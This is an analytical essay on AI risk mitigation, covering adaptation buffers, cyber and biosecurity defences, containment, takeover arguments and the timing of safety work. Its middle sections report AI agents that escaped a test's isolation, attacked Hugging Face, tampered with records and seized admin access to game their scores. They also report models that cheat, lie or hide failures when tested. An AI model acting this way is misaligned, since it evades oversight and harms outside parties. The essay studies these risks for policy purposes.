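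Most planning for advanced AI has concentrated on capability modification, which gets harder as training costs fall. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A regulator could keep its rules workable by applying them only to the most capable models at any given time, but the capabilities of older frontier models would then spread without control.

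Safeguards on the models themselves also sometimes fail. Some developers release models without them, and small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions with the right prompts, and thieves can steal the weights. Even a safeguard that works has a drawback, because a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease.

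Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with how societies adapted to cars. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because governments imposed speed limits and ran road safety campaigns, not only because people learned to be careful. But adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them.

### One attack followed through the framework

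Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which an AI system comes to cause harm, and people can intervene before each one. The table follows one of their example threats, an AI-assisted terrorist attack on infrastructure, applied here to an electricity grid.

| Step | What happens | Type of intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can break into industrial computers | Development | The company decides against it, or trains the model to refuse |
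| Diffusion | Other people get access to the model | Diffusion | The company releases it in stages and keeps the weights on its own servers |
| Use | Terrorists use it against an electricity company | Avoidance | Governments cooperate to trace and prosecute such groups |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down | Defence | Engineers find and repair the flaws first, with AI tools of their own |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power and people die | Remedy | Hospitals keep backup generators, and the grid's operators rehearse a restart |

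The three kinds of adaptation are avoidance, defence and remedy. Prosecution counts as avoidance here, even though it happens after the crime, because its main effect is to discourage other groups from trying.

Several mediocre measures can add up to good protection if they act at different steps. Suppose terrorists attempt an attack once every five years on average, half of all attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the deaths, the expected loss falls to 12.5. But if cheap AI then makes attempts eight times as common, the expected loss returns to 100.

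Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way of finding candidate measures, and don't claim that any particular one is worth its cost. The framework works better against people than against an AI system acting on its own. The threat of prison wouldn't deter such a system, so avoidance would depend on denying it the computers, money or machinery it needs.

### How long society has to adapt

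Usually only a few developers have a new capability at first. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More efficient training lets more people afford a given level of performance, and it also lets everyone get more performance for the same money. The largest spenders gain the most extra performance, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach the same level later.

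Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to keep a capability from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell. She thinks governments should use the buffer to prepare for that spread.

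The length of the buffer depends on how the capability spreads. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year. A group with $5 million would have to wait a little over four years to train its own. But if another company trains a similar model and publishes the weights, the group can download it the same day. For most people, the buffer ends when the first open-weight developer catches up.

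Current estimates put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the lag on cyber tasks holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability sometime between January and April 2027.

The real buffer could be longer or shorter than these figures suggest. Open-weight developers may train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. A very large model is expensive to run even when the weights are free. Companies also have new models for some time before release, so defenders with early access get a head start that doesn't show up when comparing release dates. But theft of the weights could end the buffer on the first day. And four months is an average, so a capability that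 is easy to copy would spread sooner.

A buffer helps people only if they know it has begun. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results before release, so that governments and companies can choose their defences while few attackers have the model.

### Cyber attack: finding flaws faster than fixing them

This strategy suits hacking well, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. If defenders get the best models first, they can fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available models. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach by restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers and limiting how much its public models help with hacking.

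Public money has also gone into automated repair. DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to harden infrastructure software before AI-assisted attacks became common. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. The developers have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and had taken a median of 32 days to do so.

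Suppose the number of machines without a given fix halves every 30 days. After four months, 6% are still exposed, and after seven months, under 1%. If the number halves every 90 days, 40% are still exposed after four months and 20% after seven. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the slowest organisations can be worse off than before. In this example, money that speeds up installation does as much good as money that delays the open-weight model, because cutting the halving time from 90 days to 45 has the same effect on exposure as doubling the buffer.

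Over the long run, defenders have advantages. They can test software before anyone uses it, they have the source code, and when they fix a flaw, it is gone for everyone who updates. The danger is greatest in the next few years, while hospitals, factories and water companies still depend on old equipment whose makers no longer issue fixes.

### Biological misuse: slower defences

Someone who wanted to use AI to cause an outbreak would still need physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and those companies can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it denies a key resource to anyone with harmful plans, whichever AI model they used.

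Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009, but companies outside the group don't have to. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A voluntary system offers little protection against a determined buyer, who can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

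Screening also has to keep up with AI. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software missed. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and helped them improve it. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This was a small-scale adaptation buffer, and it worked because friendly researchers found the weakness and only a few companies were in a position to repair it.

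If screening fails, early detection limits the damage. Health agencies already look for known diseases in sewage, and laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample to look for unfamiliar ones. Vaccines take longer. The first approved COVID-19 vaccine came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to cut that to 100 days, and governments in the G7 and G20 have endorsed the goal. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to design.

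Eleven months is longer than a four-month buffer, so vaccine makers can't wait for a dangerous model to appear before preparing. They need factories, trial plans and general designs that they can adapt to a new disease. Good masks and cleaner indoor air are more robust, because they work against many airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. The defences against biological misuse are therefore patchier than those against hacking, and a failure would be harder to reverse.

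### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would centre policy on adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, and argue that people can and should keep it under control without drastic measures. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

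"AI as Normal Technology" favours dealing with catastrophic risk through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The paper criticises non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. It argues that governments couldn't enforce non-proliferation for long as knowledge spread and costs fell. In the meantime, it argues, the policy would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect everyone. The paper also points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell marketing from fraud, whereas the recipient's email filter has more context.

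The argument is strong for harms made up of many small incidents, such as email fraud and ordinary hacking, and the measures it recommends are useful however AI develops. It is weaker where one event could be catastrophic, because resilience depends on people surviving the harm in good enough condition to learn from it. AI Snake Oil presents the slow scenario as the median outcome, not a certain one. It argues that drastic controls would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The opposite mistake, preparing for a normal technology and getting an uncontrollable one, could do even more harm, so choosing between the two approaches requires some view of how likely each outcome is.

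Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development avoids part of this dispute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that protect against them. He intends this to work even if his completion conjecture is true, because people who can't stop a technology from ever arriving may still be able to ensure that protection against it arrives first.

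It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He meant it to align models with human preferences. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that the technique also made today's chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. It made models safer to use, but it also gave companies a much stronger reason to build them. Work on vaccines or software repair seems less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't make the next AI model more capable.

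### Safeguards that have to exist before the system does

Patching and vaccines deal with harm from people misusing a capability, usually after it has spread. But a misaligned system could do harm inside the company that built it on the day it first runs. That would leave no buffer to prepare defenses, so they have to be ready beforehand. They include alignment, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings to see what it is doing), and containment (restricting what a model can reach and watching how it behaves).

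In the first of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano explained why alignment remains unsolved. Current training rewards models for high scores and increasingly produces models that cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think developers can yet rely on any of the available remedies.

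In July 2026 this problem spread from a test to an outside company. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scoring them. Christiano said, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), that the agents also tampered with records and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the evaluation.

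The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. So the isolation failed, and the monitoring did not alert anyone in time to stop the attack. The agents could already break into a real company, but the methods for containing them were not yet adequate.

Christiano compares the sequence to an attempted takeover. The agents pursued a score, found the obstacles to it and seized the system that awarded it. In his view, it differed from a takeover mainly because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks many people would doubt that a similar incident with a much stronger model could be impossible to undo. He lists several ways such an incident might end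 well. The AI might get its reward and go no further, decide that the risks were too great, or go wrong so visibly that people stopped it in time.

The incident is good evidence about containment, since a serious company failed at it during a routine test, but weaker evidence about the goals a far more capable system would have. The harm was very small, as Christiano acknowledges, and everyone involved had a chance to correct their mistakes.

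Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, says in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause and would also halt alignment research aimed at making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI. An aligned system does what its developers intend, which is reassuring only if those intentions are good. His objection matters most to a funder who thinks control is probably achievable. Anyone who expects developers to lose control will think the harm done by badly behaved owners is easier to repair than the harm done by AI that nobody controls.

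### No second try

The most serious objection to relying on mitigation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers afterwards.
2. A system produced this way will probably have goals that led to good behaviour in training but differ from what its developers wanted.
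3. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence would be able to take those resources and remove that interference.
5. So a method of alignment has to work the first time anyone applies it to a system strong enough to win.

Engineers usually make dangerous technologies safe by letting them fail and correcting the fault. Early aircraft crashed, and surviving engineers built better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is more like launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Developers can test their methods on weak systems, whose failures people can survive. But a weak system has no real opportunity to take over, so its good behaviour doesn't establish how a stronger system will behave when it could take over.

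If they are right, every kind of adaptation in the framework fails together. Deterrence does not work on a system that expects to win, defenders face an opponent that plans better than they do, and a remedy requires people who can still apply it. Multiplying the effects of several partial protections, as in the electricity grid example, gives a reassuring number only if the protections fail independently.

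Gradual progress would certainly help. If each model is only a little stronger than the one before, developers see problems such as the Hugging Face attack while they are still manageable, and can use current models to check the next. But at some step a system goes from being unable to take over to being able to, and that change in its opportunities can be abrupt even when the improvement in ability is small. Developers can also learn only from the failures they notice, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may hide the ones that matter.

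The argument's weakest points are its second and third lines. The reasoning behind them, as Amodei describes it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that training on many tasks teaches a model that power helps with nearly all of them, so the model comes to seek power in general. He answers that this is a vague argument about incentives, not proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or characters, from the text they learn from. Later training appears mostly to select among these characters instead of creating a new goal.

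That is a good reason to reject the claim that disaster is certain, but it doesn't give developers a second try. Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which models behave in strange and unpredictable ways, some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and problems can arise in training without appearing in tests. By his own account, developers could first discover a dangerous flaw in a system that was already powerful. The two sides disagree about how likely that is, and neither can measure it.

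The objection leads Yudkowsky and Soares to favour stopping development, which works only if it happens everywhere. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mounk recalls finding Soares too pessimistic about what AI would do but very optimistic that public policy could stop anybody from building it. Soares's two positions are consistent if he thinks every other plan has worse odds.

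### When attack is easier than defence

Mitigation could also fail without any misaligned AI, if a technology gives attackers an advantage that defenders can't overcome. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from cheap household materials, and cities can't survive for long, however well their citizens prepare.

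Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments have limited ability to stop individuals from acting, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use the technology destructively. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis should be taken seriously, but he doesn't claim to know that such a technology is possible.

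If a single attack can do irreversible harm, one failure of defence can be enough, just as one failure of restraint can. If 1,000 people each try once to use a weapon and defences stop 99% of attempts, about ten will succeed. A society can recover from ten successful computer intrusions, but not from ten releases of something that does irreversible harm after one. Mirror bacteria may be the nearest real example.

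Bostrom considers restricting the technology, reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, and building very effective policing and global governance. He thinks changing people's motives would be far too unreliable by itself, because the few who still wanted mass destruction could cause it. Extreme policing might work, but it would require surveillance that a bad government could use to stay in power permanently. For a true black ball, then, restricting the technology before it spreads looks much less burdensome than any defence available afterwards. In practice, it is hard to tell which capabilities are black balls. Hacking probably isn't one, given the advantages defenders have, but some biological capabilities might be.

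### How much depends on the builders

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, which people wrongly picture as fixed, like a roll of the dice. Whether a model can help with a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well its developers test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can inspect its internal workings and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He believes people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

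He is surely right that choices matter. Better monitoring would have shortened the Hugging Face attack, and an updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused requests that an earlier one had answered. Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for a company racing to superintelligence. Even if people can change the odds, their best efforts may still leave the odds bad.

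Competition also affects these choices. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He admits a tension, since the strategy works best for a company at the front, and being at the front speeds up the whole field. Rodriguez describes pressure in the other direction. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under such a rule, one careless company could lead others to weaken their safeguards.

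Christiano thinks people's choices affect the risk of an AI takeover, but he still finds the risk alarming. He opened his first lecture by saying that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds because he expects people to take more care, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

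These are personal judgements, as he says, and they have changed quickly. According to Infobae, he estimated in September a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. In mid-November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

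His evidence that AI is advancing quickly is better than his evidence that it would try to take over. On one test of tasks that would take a freelance worker about ten hours, AI systems completed under 2% acceptably a year ago and complete about 40% now. He also thinks AI achieved more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asks in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and needs more computing, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. None of this directly shows that a stronger system would try to take over. For that claim, he relies on the pattern of cheating and on the Hugging Face attack.

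Christiano expects that scoring models' work better and fixing the ways they cheat will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he doesn't think any single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He puts the chance that his own project at the Alignment Research Center will succeed closer to 10% than 50%. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If they all depended on the same assumption, such as people being able to recognise a good answer from a system cleverer than themselves, that chance would stay near 40%. Funding several lines of research therefore helps most when they would fail for different reasons.

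Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, reaches a similar view in an interview with Reed (2026). He thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a critical change as models surpass human intelligence, and he founded a non-profit, Resolution, to pursue neglected approaches.

Christiano asks for both a slowdown and safety research, and by his reasoning each depends on the other. According to Patel, he wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, if a company stopped because it saw its models going wrong, a rival might get a stolen copy and carry on. A later pause can therefore hold only if security improves first. He also wants transparency, shared safety standards and international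 coordination, so that developers and governments can recognise when to stop and do so together.

Much of the hope for alignment now rests on AI systems doing the research themselves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this because human researchers are too few and too slow, but points out that even AI researchers need time. For example, if an automated team needs six months to check an alignment method and a competitor trains the dangerous system in three, the check will come too late. People who reject all restraint while admitting that some realistic scenarios require it are in effect saying "our plan is to die" about those scenarios.

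## When to start mitigation if the arrival date is unknown

Safety research has to finish before the dangerous system runs, and nobody knows when that will be. Some people conclude that mitigation should go ahead regardless of when the capability is forecast to arrive. Others would rather wait until the danger is closer and clearer.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare, as well as on when the problem arrives. He was answering people who wanted to wait, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments wouldn't wait until 2068 to begin work.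 They would start an emergency project at once, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed.

Russell also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

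### What the asteroid comparison assumes

Under Russell's rule, the latest safe starting date is the arrival date minus the preparation time. If an asteroid is 50 years away and deflecting it takes 20 years, engineers can wait 30 years. If deflecting it might take anywhere from 10 to 45 years, a cautious government starts within five years.

Timelines still matter under this rule because the arrival date is one of its two terms. Even a distant danger can require work now, but not every measure has to start today. For example, a company that can switch on a safeguard in a week has no reason to do so decades before the danger arrives.

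The asteroid comparison also makes early work on AI safety look easier than it is. Astronomers know when the asteroid will hit, but the arrival date of superintelligence is unknown, and people could still decide not to build it. Engineers can measure the asteroid they have to deflect, whereas alignment researchers may be preparing for a system of unknown design. Some safety work, such as the training method Christiano helped invent, has also made AI more useful and sped up its development, while preparing for an asteroid doesn't bring it any closer.

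Russell used a better image in his book *Human Compatible*. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, he imagined aliens emailing humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and getting an out-of-office reply. Here the arrival date is a range and nobody knows what the aliens are like, but they are still certain to come.

### Work that gains from waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on such dangers depends on the year it is done. His argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future, so someone who waits can better choose what to work on. Suppose a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work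 anyway.

Ord set several considerations against this:

- **Changing course.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- **Building capacity.** A degree or a better-run organisation pays off in every year that follows.
- **Growth.** Invested money earns a return, and recruits bring in other recruits. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
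- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth, so extra people at the end don't help much. Ord was least sure of this one, because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that research on specific risks might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that tests whether a risk is credible, or that makes a field respectable enough to attract other academics.

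That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left plenty of time for growth. With less time, his reasoning favours more direct work, because researchers can see the problem better and there are fewer years to benefit from growth. Money invested at 3% a year after inflation buys 34% more work after ten years, but only 9% more after three.

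### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better information has another drawback, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book on controlling technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee why they would need to. By the time the need is obvious, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

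The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a new technology, and those who come to benefit from it then resist restrictions. Barnett lists one form of this, a society that depends on AI, among the developments that could end the chance of a treaty.

The dilemma was harder in 2019, when Russell's readers had little evidence about how advanced AI would misbehave. Researchers can now study models that cheat in training and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Governments can still impose controls, although businesses rely on AI more each year. People therefore probably know enough to begin useful work, and nobody can say how long controls will remain practical.

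In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) advised people to favour decisions they could reverse or correct, rather than try to predict better. He also advised avoiding the long lead times and large scale that make a mature technology inflexible. This is good advice for a funder choosing between a research grant renewable each year and a ten-year building programme. It helps less with a system that might remove people's ability to correct it, because they would have to recognise the mistake before making it.

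### Why unlikely early dates deserve extra work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), considered how many people could help before dangerous AI arrives, which Ord's advice had left out. If it arrives soon, only those already working on the problem can help, but if it arrives late, many others will have time to contribute. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has already been done, so an hour aimed at early arrival may achieve more even if early arrival is unlikely.

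His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand or so. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year is worth about 100 times as much in the smaller field. More generally, its value is proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is the total work done by the deadline.

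Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, with AI that arrives later (L), 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of a little extra work on each is

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)].

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well people can aim today's work at it, and r is the total work it will receive. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable, although early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely.

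That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt built a second one in which work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1% to a field now leaves it 1% larger from then on. The ratio becomes

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)],

where h is the work people have done so far. The median estimate for the last term was 3, giving 0.66, so work on later arrival came out about half again as valuable. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither case deserved neglect and that the results weakly favoured more attention to early arrival.

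The results are sensitive to uncertain estimates. Only five to eight people estimated each quantity, and their answers for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone moves the first model's result from about 0.5 to 10. The results also depend on the logarithm, which implies some chance that the problem is easy enough to solve quickly. Someone confident that alignment needs 20 years of research should expect almost nothing from two years of it, and would do better to seek delay.

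### What forecasters expect now

Most of the current argument is about dates that Cotton-Barratt would have called soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Zvi puts the probability at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

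Ord expects a longer wait. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. According to Wiblin, Ord kept that median in a later interview but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
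| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ord, in the Forethought essay | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, as Ord reports in the Forethought essay | AI that automates all remote work | Median 2045 |

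Different definitions explain some of the gap. An AI that takes over research inside one company, for example, could arrive well before the world's rate of progress doubles. But definitions can't explain all of it, and large groups disagree as widely as individuals. Ord cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 80% interval for their combined forecast stretched from years to centuries. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) fell over five years from about 50 years away to about 5.

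The AI Futures Project changed its forecast largely because of one report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that result below 4%. They published quickly and said the post might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. An estimate about one company is weak evidence for a date, but several of their simpler methods, which also used other evidence, pointed to 2027 or 2028 too.

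Forecasts like these can change faster than a funder can carry out a plan. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group reported little further change. By November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

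The AI Futures Project explained in August that it forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects a pause or waiting period to become law would need to add time to the forecasts.

Ord argues that governments should not pick whichever credible date suits them, just as a mayor should not ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He adds that they should not wait for experts to agree, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events occur.

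### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder thinks a capability has a 30% chance of arriving in years 1 to 3, a 40% chance in years 4 to 15 (spread evenly over those years), a 20% chance later and a 10% chance of never arriving.

A three-year project that starts now will be ready for any arrival from year 4 onwards, so its chance of being ready in time is 40% + 20% = 60%. If the funder waits five years, the project finishes at the end of year 8 and misses five of the twelve years in the middle period. That lowers its chance to (7 ÷ 12) × 40% + 20%, or about 43%. The next table covers other projects and delays, and assumes that the first 30% is also spread evenly over its three years.

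| Time the project takes | Ready in time if begun now | Begun after one year | Begun after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 years | 60% | 57% | 43% |
| 10 years | 37% | 33% | 20% |

Starting now gives the best chance in every row, and would do so for any set of dates, because finishing earlier can't make a project too late. The dates determine how much waiting reduces that chance. In 30% of cases the three-year project can't help at all, and the funder has only whatever people can put in place quickly.

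Waiting may still be right if the funder learns enough from it. The three-year project would have to become nearly 40% more effective to make up for a five-year wait, but only 6% more effective to make up for a one-year wait. If Ord is right that badly aimed research can lose nine-tenths of its value, waiting could easily improve theoretical work on a system of unknown design by either amount. It would not improve tested backups that much, because organisations already know how to make them. A funder can often avoid the choice by starting now and reviewing the project's direction after a year.

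Someone who believes the AI Futures Project would expect the capability much sooner, with perhaps a 70% chance that it arrives in years 1 to 3, 15% in years 4 to 15, 10% later and 5% never. The three-year project is then ready in time in 25% of cases if it begins now and 19% if it begins after five years. Starting now is still better, but most of the good the funder can do comes from measures that take months.

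### Which measures depend on the date

Zvi thinks a plan is not good if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it counts on 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer. Few single measures avoid both problems, so people need a mixture.

| Measure | If the capability arrives within three years | If it arrives in ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tested backups, passkeys and faster repair of software | Helps | Helps, and stops ordinary criminals meanwhile |
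| Masks and cleaner indoor air | Helps wherever people have them in time | Helps, including against natural outbreaks |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities before release | Helps | Helps, if testers keep replacing the tests |
| Better security for model weights | Helps, if companies hurry | Helps |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Helps | May fail if AI designs change |
| Agreements with today's leading companies | Helps | May not cover whoever leads by then |
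| Replacing old equipment in hospitals and water companies | Mostly too late | Helps |
| New research fields and doctoral training | Mostly too late | Can help a great deal |
| A treaty with inspections | Too late unless governments move very fast | Helps |

The measures in the first four rows make sense for either arrival date. Each is quick to start or useful for other reasons, and none requires guessing who will build the capability.

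Measures suited to today's AI can lose their value over a longer wait. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before his essay. By 2035, he thinks, other companies may lead the field, China may have overtaken the United States in chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Monitoring models for bad intentions, for example, depends partly on current models writing out much of their reasoning in words. Ord regards this as an extraordinary safety advantage, according to Wiblin, and thinks research that removed it in exchange for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done.

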